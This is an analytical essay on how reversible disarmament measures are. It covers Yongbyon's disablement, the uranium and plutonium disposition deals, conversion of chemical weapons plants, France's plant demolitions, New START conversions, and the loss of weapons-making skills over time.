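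North Korea shut the site again in July 2007 and began disabling it that November, with American technicians supervising. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008) includes a report by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who inspected the work in February 2008. In the fuel factory, workers had removed tanks, furnaces and lathes. At the reactor, they had cut cooling pipes, stripped out the wooden interior of the cooling tower and begun to unload the 8,000 fuel rods. At the reprocessing plant, they had removed the machinery that brought used fuel in but left the sealed rooms beyond it intact because these still held dangerous waste.

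The workers put the removed equipment in storage. Hecker concluded that North Korea had decided to stop making plutonium if the other governments kept their promises, but had preserved the option to resume if they did not.

He estimated that North Korea could restart everything in 6 to 12 months, or in 12 to 18 months if it finished unloading the reactor and also sold or disabled its unused fuel. Fuel was the bottleneck because North Korea had fewer than a quarter of the finished rods it needed for a full load. It also had a large stock of bare rods for another reactor, but it would have to machine them and cover them in metal. He thought this would take close to a year. The diplomats had asked North Korea to bend or sell these rods, but it refused.

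In June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower on television. The demolition gave the Bush administration a memorable symbol of the disablement, but it added little or no time to a restart. In Crail's 2010 article *Work at North Korea Reactor Site Unclear*, Hecker said that preparing the fuel might take up to six months, during which North Korea "could easily reconstruct the cooling tower". Reconnecting the cut pipes would take a week at most.

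He had thought that North Korea would probably need months to reverse the steps at the reprocessing plant. But during a dispute with Washington in September 2008, North Korean engineers reinstalled the equipment in two to three weeks. They disabled it again in October, after the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

In April 2009 North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors. It then finished unloading the reactor and reprocessed the used rods, which yielded about another bomb's worth of plutonium. It did not have to restart the reactor, because the plutonium was already in the fuel. Unloading the rods had counted as disablement and did more than any other step to delay a restart, but because the rods stayed in the country, it also left their plutonium ready to extract.

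The reactor itself stayed idle for another four years. *Satellite Images Show New Construction at North Korea’s Plutonium Production Reactor* (2013), published on the website 38 North, reported no work there on 7 February 2013 but new digging by 29 March. Days later the government announced that it would restart the reactor. The analysts thought a new cooling tower might take up to six months to build, but that connecting the old reactor to a riverside pump house built for a new one next door could cut the work to weeks, provided North Korea had fuel.

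North Korea did use the pump house. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) reported steam rising from the generator building by 31 August. That was about five months after the announcement, close to the six months that experts had predicted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons*. The match is weak evidence that the prediction was sound, because nobody outside knew when North Korea had decided to restart or how much fuel it had already prepared. The head of the IAEA said that without access his inspectors could not be certain the reactor was running.

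Even then, North Korea had no new plutonium. It had to run the reactor, then let the used fuel cool, then reprocess it. Hecker expected North Korea to run the reactor for two years and to have 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium within three, according to CISAC's *North Korea reactor restart sets back denuclearization*. Another analyst thought new plutonium was about 18 months away. The reconstitution time was therefore some months for the reactor but two years or more for plutonium production.

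The improvised cooling system needed more river water than the cooling tower did, and floods in July 2013 filled its intakes with sand. North Korea seems to have laid temporary pipes to reach open water, according to 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014).

Neglect caused a more lasting loss than any of the agreed steps. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea stopped building two much larger reactors. By 2008 Hecker judged that neither could be saved and that North Korea would have to start again. Their decay, without any demolition, limited plutonium production to about one bomb's worth a year for the next five to ten years.

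North Korea also opened a second route to fissile material. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes finding 2,000 centrifuges in November 2010 in the building where he had checked the disabled fuel-rod equipment in February 2008. North Korean engineers said they had begun converting the building in April 2009. The conversion made fuel for the old reactor harder to produce, but Hecker calculated that the centrifuges, if rearranged, could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. The disablement steps had not covered enrichment, which North Korea had denied pursuing.

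## Destroying, converting or storing materials and plants

North Korea lost little by blowing up its cooling tower at Yongbyon, because it kept the used fuel rods and could still extract their plutonium. A state that gives up a material or a plant can destroy it, convert it to a permitted use or store it under some form of monitoring. Storage is nearly always the easiest to undo. Conversion may be almost as hard to undo as destruction, depending on what the state converts.

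### Bomb uranium into reactor fuel

Bomb uranium is easy to convert, because power reactors run on the same isotope at a lower concentration. In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from scrapped warheads and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel over 20 years. Officials assumed 25 kilograms per warhead, so they described the deal as disposing of 20,000 warheads.

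Russian workers cut the warhead parts into metal shavings, heated the shavings into oxide, purified the oxide and turned it into a gas. They then mixed this gas with a second stream of uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent. Bomb uranium contains too much of another isotope, uranium-234, for American fuel standards, so the workers made the second stream from leftover uranium that had little of it, although natural uranium would have been simpler to use. Each tonne of bomb uranium became about 29 tonnes of fuel. American instruments at the mixing point measured the enrichment and flow in the two incoming pipes and the outgoing one.

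The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. By then Russia had earned about $17 billion, and the fuel had supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the 20 years.

Dilution alone was a modest barrier, because reactor fuel has already had most of the enrichment work that bomb uranium needs. By a rough calculation, if Russia had kept the diluted uranium, it could have recovered all 500 tonnes of bomb uranium with about 23 million units of separative work. Its enrichment plants can do slightly more than that in a year. The change became permanent only when American reactors burned the fuel. Dilution would be a much bigger obstacle for a country with no enrichment plant, because it would have to build one first.

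The deal also left Russia with its enrichment plants and several hundred more tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so it could still make far more warheads than it deployed. But the deal removed a stock that a later government could have turned into weapons or an unpaid guard could have stolen. In 1993 theft worried Washington at least as much as Russian rearmament did.

### The plutonium agreement

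Engineers can dilute highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes again. There is no supply of harmless plutonium to dilute plutonium with. Engineers can mix it with another substance, but chemists with a suitable plant can take it out again.

Using plutonium as reactor fuel creates a stronger barrier to its reuse in weapons. A factory first mixes plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. In the reactor some of the plutonium splits, and the rest ends up with a higher proportion of plutonium-240, which makes designing a bomb harder but not impossible. Recovering the remaining plutonium would also require a reprocessing plant. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed making surplus weapons plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary used fuel. But MOX costs more to make than ordinary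 fuel even if the plutonium is free, so no buyer would pay for the disposal as American power companies had done with the uranium.

In the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000, Russia and the United States each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium no longer needed for defence. Under a 2010 amendment, each side would burn its plutonium in reactors, or use another method if both agreed to it in writing.

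The United States began building a MOX factory at Savannah River, South Carolina, in 2007, and its estimated cost rose several-fold. In February 2016 the Obama administration proposed abandoning the factory and diluting the plutonium instead. Workers would mix the plutonium oxide with a powder of secret composition, chosen to make recovery difficult, and seal it in drums. They would bury the drums about 650 metres down in a New Mexico salt bed, which would slowly close around them. In 2018 the Energy Department estimated the lifetime cost of dilution and burial at about $20 billion, against $49 billion for MOX, and cancelled the factory.

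President Putin objected in April 2016 that the United States could dig up the buried plutonium and use it in weapons again. This was chemically possible, because dilution leaves the isotopes unchanged and anyone who separated the plutonium would have weapons-grade metal. It was less of a military concern, because the United States would have to reopen a salt mine and build a special plant to recover the plutonium, when it already had thousands of intact pits stored in Texas. Putin's legal complaint was stronger, since the United States had decided to change the method without waiting for Russia's written consent.

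In October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement. *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016) reports that his decree cited "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its inability to meet its obligations. The conditions for resuming went far beyond plutonium and included an end to American sanctions and a cut in US forces in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000. By then a written promise about burial probably would not have saved the agreement, though one in 2014 or 2015 might have.

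Russia formally withdrew from the agreement on 27 October 2025. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts that tracks these stocks, says in *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) that the agreement never legally took effect because Russia never officially published the 2011 law ratifying it. The Hiroshima Report's *Irreversibility* (2023), from a Japanese series that tracks disarmament, gives the more usual account, in which it took effect in July 2011. Putin's 2016 decree promised that Russia would not use the 34 tonnes of plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose, and the withdrawal law did not cancel that promise. IPFM concludes that the promise appears to remain in force unless a later presidential decree revokes it, although its legal status is unclear.

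The United States changed course again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to most of the dilution work. In October the Energy Department offered surplus plutonium to industry to make into reactor fuel (IPFM, 2025). The United States had promised roughly the same use in 2000. Twenty-five years after the signing, most of the 68 tonnes is still in storage.

Conversion can also turn a disarmament plant into a weapons plant. The US agency that runs the warhead programme has proposed converting the cancelled MOX factory to make plutonium pits, according to the Hiroshima Report.

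### The rules for chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure for plants. Its first step, closure, is close to disablement. The owner must disconnect the production equipment, fit blank plates over pipes so that nobody can add or remove chemicals, and block road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors check the closure and return to confirm that the plant stays closed.

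The owner must then demolish the plant. It must submit a detailed plan at least 180 days before starting, and inspectors monitor the work until the plant is gone. The owner may first use the plant temporarily to destroy its stock of chemical weapons, but must still demolish it afterwards.

A state that wants to convert a plant instead of destroying it must explain what the plant will make and why the state needs it. The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation, and the conference of all parties decides and can attach conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than a comparable civilian one, so the owner must destroy the equipment specialised for weapons work and remove the features that distinguish the building from an ordinary factory. The original parties had six years, until April 2003, to finish converting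 their plants.

Unlike a demolished plant, a converted plant needs continued inspections. For ten years after the OPCW certifies the conversion, inspectors have a right of access to the whole plant at any time. After that, the Executive Council decides what further checks to make.

Most of the 23 converted plants were in Russia, which wanted to keep its factories working. They included parts of a complex in Volgograd that had made the nerve agents sarin and soman. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, after the deadline for conversions had passed, so the parties changed the rule to let it convert a plant at Rabta to make medicines.

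A converted plant still has its building, power, drainage and some general equipment, and perhaps a trained workforce. These might save its owner a year or two if it decided to make nerve agents again, but a state with a large chemical industry could save the same time by using any of dozens of other factories. Converting a plant instead of demolishing it therefore probably made Russia's disarmament only slightly easier to reverse. It made a bigger difference in Libya, which had few such factories.

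### Marcoule and Pierrelatte

France demolished its plants for making fissile material and is still paying for the work. At Marcoule in the Rhône valley, three reactors, G1, G2 and G3, produced plutonium, and a plant called UP1 extracted it from the used fuel. At nearby Pierrelatte, France enriched uranium by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, an older method than the centrifuge. It stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1992 and highly enriched uranium in 1996, when President Jacques Chirac announced that all these plants would close for good.

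After six years of preparation, workers at Pierrelatte began demolition in 2002. They took apart and shredded 4,000 diffusers, the vessels that held the barriers, and removed 1,200 kilometres of pipe. The work produced 20,000 tonnes of waste. According to CEA (2026), the French atomic energy commission, the phase covering the enrichment equipment, the part that posed a proliferation risk, ended in 2010.

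Marcoule is taking much longer. Workers have finished a first phase of clean-up and dismantling at the three reactors, but the second has to wait until France opens a disposal site for the waste. Inside G2, a concrete casing three metres thick surrounds 1,200 tonnes of graphite.

The forecast cost and duration have also grown. France's *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010) forecast a total cost of €6 billion and completion at UP1 in 2035. France's *National report pursuant to actions 5, 20 and 21* (2022) forecast €12 billion and completion in 2040, with €4 billion already spent.

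Most of that money pays for radioactive clean-up rather than for making the dismantling irreversible. The French government says that dismantling became irreversible in the mid-2000s, and by 2010 it had spent only €2 billion. If both statements are right, France made the plants unusable for about a sixth of the expected total. It would have had to pay for the clean-up eventually, whatever its disarmament policy. The French nuclear safety regulator, ASN, warned that dismantling old plants usually creates far more waste than running them did, and named Pierrelatte and UP1 as examples. A government that cares mainly about rebuilding time could therefore destroy the key equipment first and clean up the site over decades.

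France opened the sites to representatives of more than 40 states in September 2008, and to independent experts and foreign journalists in 2009. These were visits rather than inspections, but they were probably enough to confirm the dismantling, since a visitor can see that 4,000 diffusers are missing. Nobody outside France could learn from the visits how much bomb material the plants had made.

The plant closures froze France's stock of weapons uranium and plutonium, which is far larger than its arsenal needs, although CEA presents them as freezing the size of nuclear arsenals. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of warheads and said France would stop publishing the total. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, then told a newspaper that France had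 kept enough uranium and plutonium from warheads it scrapped after the Cold War to make the new ones.

IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials* (2026) estimates that France has about 6 tonnes of plutonium and 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons. It estimates that 300 warheads, the limit France had set itself, contain about 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. At that rate, the stock would be enough for about 1,500 warheads. France does have a shortage of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a warhead's yield. Half of any tritium stock decays in about 12 years, so France has had to arrange new production in a civilian power reactor at Civaux.

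If France's stock of weapons material ever ran out, it would still have a commercial centrifuge plant at Tricastin, the complex that includes Pierrelatte, and a commercial reprocessing plant at La Hague. Using either to make weapons material would break the moratorium France announced in 1996 and provoke strong diplomatic protests, but it would take much less time than rebuilding the old plants.

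The Hiroshima Report quotes papers for the 2022 NPT review conference in which Norway and Britain noted that irreversible steps do not necessarily lead to disarmament. The demolition of Pierrelatte is a good example. It is about as irreversible as any in the nuclear field, but it put no practical limit on France's arsenal, which the country decided to enlarge 16 years after workers removed the last of the enrichment equipment.

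### Bombers and submarines under New START

New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, gave each side until February 2018 to get down to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and to 800 missile launchers and bombers in total. Each side could destroy its surplus launchers and bombers or convert them so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

The United States used all three methods. Crews filled about 100 disused missile silos with earth and gravel. They removed the missiles from 50 other silos but kept those silos in working order, which the treaty allowed as long as they counted towards the limit of 800. The United States also converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, which then no longer counted towards the limit.

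The Navy wanted fewer missiles without losing any of its 14 Ohio-class missile submarines, each of which had 24 launch tubes. It therefore disabled four tubes on each submarine by removing the gas generators that push a missile out and bolting the hatches shut. The Air Force removed the equipment crews use to arm nuclear weapons from the bombers, which kept flying with conventional weapons.

When the 2018 deadline arrived, Russia announced that it had met the limits but could not confirm that the United States had. Its foreign ministry argued that Russian inspectors could not verify that the American alterations had made the launchers and bombers incapable of nuclear use. It also rejected the relabelling of four silos as training silos. Counting the 56 launchers, 41 bombers and four silos, it claimed that the United States was 101 over the limit. The United States replied that it had followed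 the treaty, and the two countries were still arguing when they extended it in 2021.

Much of this was a dispute about whether a launcher counts as incapable when it cannot currently fire a nuclear missile, or only when restoring it would take major work. A silo full of gravel clearly cannot return to its old use without major work, but a launcher with a bolted hatch might. Compared with the chemical weapons plants, whose owners had to destroy the specialised equipment, the American tubes were closer to being disabled than converted.

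A budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 supports the Russian view. It set aside $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes so they could take more missiles, and barred the Navy from committing the money before 1 March 2026, just after the treaty was due to expire. For all 56 tubes, that is about $1.1 million each. If the United States had scrapped submarines instead, getting 56 tubes back would have required three or four new submarines at around $9 billion each and taken a decade or more.

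The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits, data exchanges and inspection rights. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The silos stayed filled. The tubes and bombers also stayed converted, but no treaty now prevents the United States from restoring them, and Russia can no longer inspect them.

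Either country could expand its deployed arsenal most quickly by adding stored warheads to missiles that carry fewer than they could, without restoring any launchers. New START did not require either side to dismantle retired warheads. The United States dismantled 11,638 between 1994 and 2020, according to the Hiroshima Report, but did so unilaterally.

### When conversion is worth it

Conversion has a strong case when it pays for itself. The uranium deal ran for its full 20 years, through NATO's enlargement, the Kosovo war and the Russian invasion of Georgia. Its worst interruption, in 1998 and 1999, came from a dispute over who would pay for the natural uranium in the fuel, and it ended when Western companies agreed to buy it. The plutonium agreement had a similar aim, but it cost both governments money every year, and it stalled. France paid for demolition out of its own budget, but it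 was rich and acted unilaterally. Russia in 1993 could not have afforded to destroy its uranium without a buyer.

Another reason for conversion is to keep workers employed. In the early 1990s Russia's weapons plants had thousands of skilled workers with little or no pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge abroad. Blending uranium or making civilian chemicals kept some of them at home in legal jobs. The United States had likewise turned its germ-weapon laboratories over to medical and other civilian research. But conversion can also keep dangerous skills in practice, whereas demolishing a plant scatters the people who have them.

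Conversion also carries little risk where the plant was never the bottleneck, as with one chemical factory among dozens. It carries far more where the plant makes fissile material, because an enrichment plant converted to civilian work can still enrich uranium. Cliff and colleagues' list of measures allows conversion for pit factories but not for enrichment plants.

The argument for conversion is much weaker when the conversion can be undone by putting a few parts back. Its value then depends mostly on continued inspection, which depends on the treaty. Factories that made ozone-destroying gases pose a similar problem, because an owner who can still sell the gas has a reason to restart the old line. A government that doubts a treaty will last should therefore press for destruction of whatever would take longest to rebuild, and be ready to pay for it, but it can be more flexible about the rest.

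## Skills that fade when the work stops

When a state demolishes a plant under a treaty, the plant's staff still know how to run it. Their skills fade over time as they retire, change jobs and lose practice. If training a new workforce takes longer than building a new plant, this loss of skills may add more to the reconstitution time than the demolition did.

### The case for uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that textbooks hold only part of what bomb-makers need. They were replying to the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics will always be in the textbooks. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. In a newspaper article, *Isn't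 it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do and few can explain.

If weapon-makers die without training successors, their tacit knowledge is lost. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a later version of the argument, MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough for this to happen. A government that wanted to build the bomb again would still have the physics, the drawings and perhaps some old parts. But it would have to work out the missing skills by trial and error, which is closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

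Part of the evidence comes from the wartime American bomb project. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb well, and some thought making one would be simple once they had the fissile material. The first staffing plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because practical matters that had looked easy turned out to be hard.

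MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs did not replace judgement, which they had learned by working beside experienced colleagues and watching tests. Only a few dozen people in the country had the full experience, and their number was falling. One of them, John Richter, was credited with 42 tested warheads when he retired from Los Alamos, according to Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, while China had tested 45 in its entire history.

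The third kind of evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing nuclear weapon. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took longer still, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

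MacKenzie concedes that these comparisons are weaker than they look. Both countries had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress judgement and testing. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb did so faster than it had, which suggests that some steps depend much less on tacit skill.

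The main objection is that a later builder would start with several advantages. It would know that a bomb is possible. The Soviet government doubted this until 1945, and gave its project top priority once it was convinced. A later builder would also know which approaches had worked, and could buy equipment that earlier builders had to make. A civilian nuclear industry would supply people who had handled similar materials. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept all of this, and do not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

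MacKenzie and Spinardi's best reply about equipment is Iraq, which bought a great deal of it abroad and still had no weapon after some 15 years of work. Inspectors found that its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back. Ford thinks a second build would be far easier than the first, but Foreign Policy In Focus quotes him as writing that relearning after a long absence can be "terribly hard". "Uninvented" is probably too strong a word for what MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. Their evidence supports a delay, perhaps of several years, but gives little indication of its length.

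### Pits after Rocky Flats

The United States has twice lost a weapons skill without meaning to. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, began making plutonium pits for American warheads in 1952 and at its peak made more than 1,000 a year. Federal agents raided it in June 1989 over suspected environmental crimes, and production stopped later that year. Officials expected to restart it, but the Cold War ended first, and the government demolished the plant and cleaned up the site. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that the closure left the government little choice but to stop making the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles. Officials estimated that moving the work elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

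In 1996 the Energy Department gave the job of making pits to Los Alamos, which already had experience making small numbers of them for nuclear tests. Los Alamos delivered its first pits fit for the arsenal in 2007, 11 years after the assignment and 18 years after Rocky Flats stopped production. It made 11 pits that year and about 30 in all before production ended around 2011. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in the plutonium building over safety concerns, partly because many of the specialists who guard against accidental chain reactions had left. Full operations took years to resume.

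Los Alamos is now restarting pit production for the second time. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the warhead programme, certified the first pit for a new warhead in October 2024. The law required it to make at least 10 pits in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether it had met the requirement, the agency declined to answer, citing secrecy. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*).

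The plan is to make 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant in the shell of the cancelled MOX factory at Savannah River (Government Accountability Office, *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate*, 2023). The law set 2030 as the deadline, and Wright still gives that date, although the Savannah River plant will not be ready by then.

The cost of that plant has risen steeply. In 2021 the Energy Department expected to spend between $6.9 billion and $11.1 billion and to finish by 2032 or 2035, according to Defense Daily's *DOE Approves Cost Range for S.C. Nuke Core Factory*. Liang's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the estimate was more than $22 billion, with completion in September 2035. In October the agency set the cost of the main building at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion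 baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). As of April 2026 it had no full estimate for the two sites together and told GAO to expect one in December.

NNSA hopes to make up some of the shortfall at Los Alamos. In an internal memo of February 2026, the agency asked for 60 pits a year there by the end of 2028, with the capability to reach 100. But a senior agency official told senators to expect the capability to make only 30 a year by 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor.

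If Savannah River opens on time, the United States will have taken about 46 years to regain a fraction of the output it lost in 1989. A state that urgently needed pits might rebuild faster. The United States had thousands of intact pits in storage and no urgent use for new ones, and in the mid-2000s Congress refused to pay for a large replacement plant. Rocky Flats went from groundbreaking to production in about a year, at the height of the arms race, and later had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. A frightened government might accept such risks again. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is already cutting safety corners to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

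The case is therefore better evidence about money, safety rules and urgency than about skill. It suggests that a peacetime government with modern safety standards should expect to need a decade or more, even if an experienced laboratory does the work.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a better test of lost skill, because the builders had a definite order and a new plant. It is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a submarine missile warhead that the United States made between 1978 and 1987. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made Fogbank then closed. In 2000 NNSA decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more of the material. By then the agency had lost nearly all its knowledge of how to make it, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Records were missing or incomplete, as Desmond (2016) recounts in *Chasing Fogbank*, and most of the people who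 had done the work had retired or moved on.

NNSA built a new plant for about $50 million while also making small amounts at a temporary site and looking for a less hazardous substitute, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. It succeeded in making usable Fogbank in 2008, eight years after the decision. GAO reported in 2009 that the problems with Fogbank had added $69 million to the cost and delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year.

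A Los Alamos journal explained in 2009 what had gone wrong. The old process had worked partly because an ingredient from a supplier contained an impurity. The modern ingredient was cleaner, so the new Fogbank came out wrong, and engineers had to discover why. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so neither keeping more careful records nor bringing the old staff back from retirement would have solved this problem.

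Interested parties disagree about how serious the loss was. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, NNSA described the trouble as normal for any complex new production line, made worse by retirements, and said the new material was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that NNSA could make Fogbank again as soon as it gave the work some emphasis, and that officials had exaggerated the loss to justify designing new warheads. Both accounts fit the eight-year delay, which includes time when the work was not a priority.

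Much of the difficulty came from having to reproduce an old material exactly, because the United States no longer tested warheads and wanted no changes it could not check. A state rebuilding from nothing could choose a design that did not need the material. Fogbank shows how hard it is to copy a particular product after a gap, which is narrower than rebuilding a capability. Fogbank was not the last such gap. In November 2026 the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country could again make another specialised warhead material.

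### How fast a factory forgets

Neither case gives a rate of forgetting, but records from civilian industry do. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour hours for each. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses these records to measure how much the company learned and forgot. Engineers' usual rule was that the hours needed per aircraft fall by 20 per cent each time total output doubles, and Lockheed's early planes followed it. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth of the first. After that the hours began to rise, although Lockheed was still building planes.

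Benkard's explanation is that a firm loses production experience over time. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Lockheed often could not rehire the workers it laid off. Union rules also let senior staff move into other jobs, so one vacancy could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

His formula treats experience as a stock, measured in planes. Each month the company keeps a fixed share of the previous month's experience and adds the planes it has just built. The share that best fitted the records was 0.96, so Lockheed lost about 4 per cent of its experience every month. The hours needed to build the next plane fall by 35 to 40 per cent each time the stock doubles.

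Suppose Lockheed had 100 planes' worth of experience and then built nothing for a year. If it kept 96 per cent of its experience each month, it would have 61 planes' worth left. On Benkard's estimates, the next plane would then take roughly 40 per cent more hours than it would have before the stop. After five idle years, about 9 planes' worth would remain.

Experience also fades when work slows. If the same company built two planes a month, it would gain two planes' worth of experience in the first month and lose four. Its stock would shrink towards 50 planes' worth, where a 4 per cent monthly loss equals the two planes gained. A weapons plant that made a handful of items a year to maintain its skills would lose skill in the same way, though less than a closed plant would.

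Benkard also found that skills were surprisingly specific. Lockheed built a shorter version of the TriStar in the same plants, and experience with one version counted only about 70 per cent towards the other. He takes this as an upper limit on what carries over between different aircraft programmes. If weapons work is similar, a civilian nuclear industry preserves only part of the skill a weapons programme needs.

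Lockheed never stopped production for years at a time, so the five-year figure extends the formula well beyond the data. The 4 per cent includes the effects of layoffs and job changes as well as individual forgetting, and a government could reduce it by keeping its staff. Earlier studies of other industries, however, found faster forgetting. Most importantly, forgetting made Lockheed's planes more expensive but never impossible to build. Even if Lockheed had forgotten everything, its next plane would have taken as much labour as its first, about six times as much as its best. A government that badly wanted a weapon could pay for the extra labour.

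### What it takes to keep a weapons complex going

If experience is lost whenever work slows, a country that wants to stay able to make warheads must keep replacing it. Ritchie, who teaches international security at the University of York, builds his account of irreversibility on this point. He describes a weapons complex as a system of four things that must stay connected. Materials are the plants, tools and stocks, and competencies are the skills of the staff. Meanings are the shared beliefs that make the work seem necessary and respectable, and institutions are the offices, career paths and routines that fund the work and recruit people to do it. He takes the first three from studies of how technologies rise and decline, and adds institutions himself.

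The complex begins to decline when the connections between its parts break, and how hard it is to recover depends on how far the decline goes. In what scholars call weak decline, a state has stopped production, but the parts of the system are still there and could be reconnected fairly easily. In strong decline, the equipment has been scrapped, the people who knew the work have left, and the law may forbid production. Recovery is still possible, but very hard. North Korea's cut pipes and stored machinery at Yongbyon were a case of weak decline, since the engineers who had removed the equipment were there to put it back.

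Ritchie tests the idea on the United States in the 1990s, when it began to lose the ability to maintain its nuclear arsenal even though it kept a large one. Without the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons mattered less to American security, and senior officials lost interest. Military officers no longer saw a future in nuclear careers, and the laboratories struggled to recruit and keep senior staff. Rocky Flats closed, and in 1994 safety violations shut the Oak Ridge plant that made uranium parts for several years. The decline was not planned as disarmament, though some critics in Congress suspected it was.

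The US government reversed the decline by spending heavily on new laboratories, simulations and recruitment, under a programme to maintain the stockpile without nuclear tests. The effort continues, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving and passing on what its weapons staff know.

Nuclear testing shows how hard it is to keep a skill on standby. The United States last tested a warhead in 1992, and from 1993 presidential policy required the Energy Department to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The department kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and listed retired experts it could call back. Yet in 2021 a Johns Hopkins University laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet that deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was out of use. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official,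 had written in 2016 that there was "essentially no test readiness" and that the country would have to reinvent the process. If a rich nuclear power with a legal duty and a continuing weapons programme could not keep this skill ready, a disarmed state would probably find it harder to keep a whole complex on standby.

The time needed to rebuild keeps growing after the last building has come down, as long as nobody keeps the skills in practice. A disarmed state would be most able to rebuild in the first few years, while its experts are still of working age, so inspectors should watch it most closely then. They cannot measure how much skill has been lost, but they can look for things that preserve it, such as weapons research budgets, recruitment and exercises. A treaty that leaves a large stockpile laboratory open would preserve much of the ability to rebuild that demolition is supposed to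 remove. But closing the laboratory too early could make it harder to take the warheads apart safely, because that work needs the same experts.

No established nuclear power has ever disarmed, so Ritchie has to reason from the United States, which was trying not to disarm. He acknowledges this weakness in his evidence. The American weapons complex did begin to deteriorate on its own, but the government noticed and paid to repair it. Ritchie also accepts that some knowledge would survive among former staff and in a civilian nuclear industry. A simple bomb delivered by aircraft would be much easier to recreate than a compact warhead for a long-range missile. The loss of skills would therefore hinder a state that wanted its old arsenal back more than one that would settle for a few crude weapons.

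## Declared and actual termination: biological weapons

Weapons skills fade only when people stop practising them, and a government can announce the end of a programme while its staff keep working. The United States announced in 1969 that it would give up biological weapons and, with a few exceptions, did so. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising to end its germ-weapon programme, and then expanded it.

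### Nixon's decision

The United States had worked on germ weapons since the Second World War. Scientists developed them at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the Army produced them at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, no administration had reviewed germ weapons policy for more than 15 years. He ordered a study that spring at the urging of his defence secretary, Melvin Laird.

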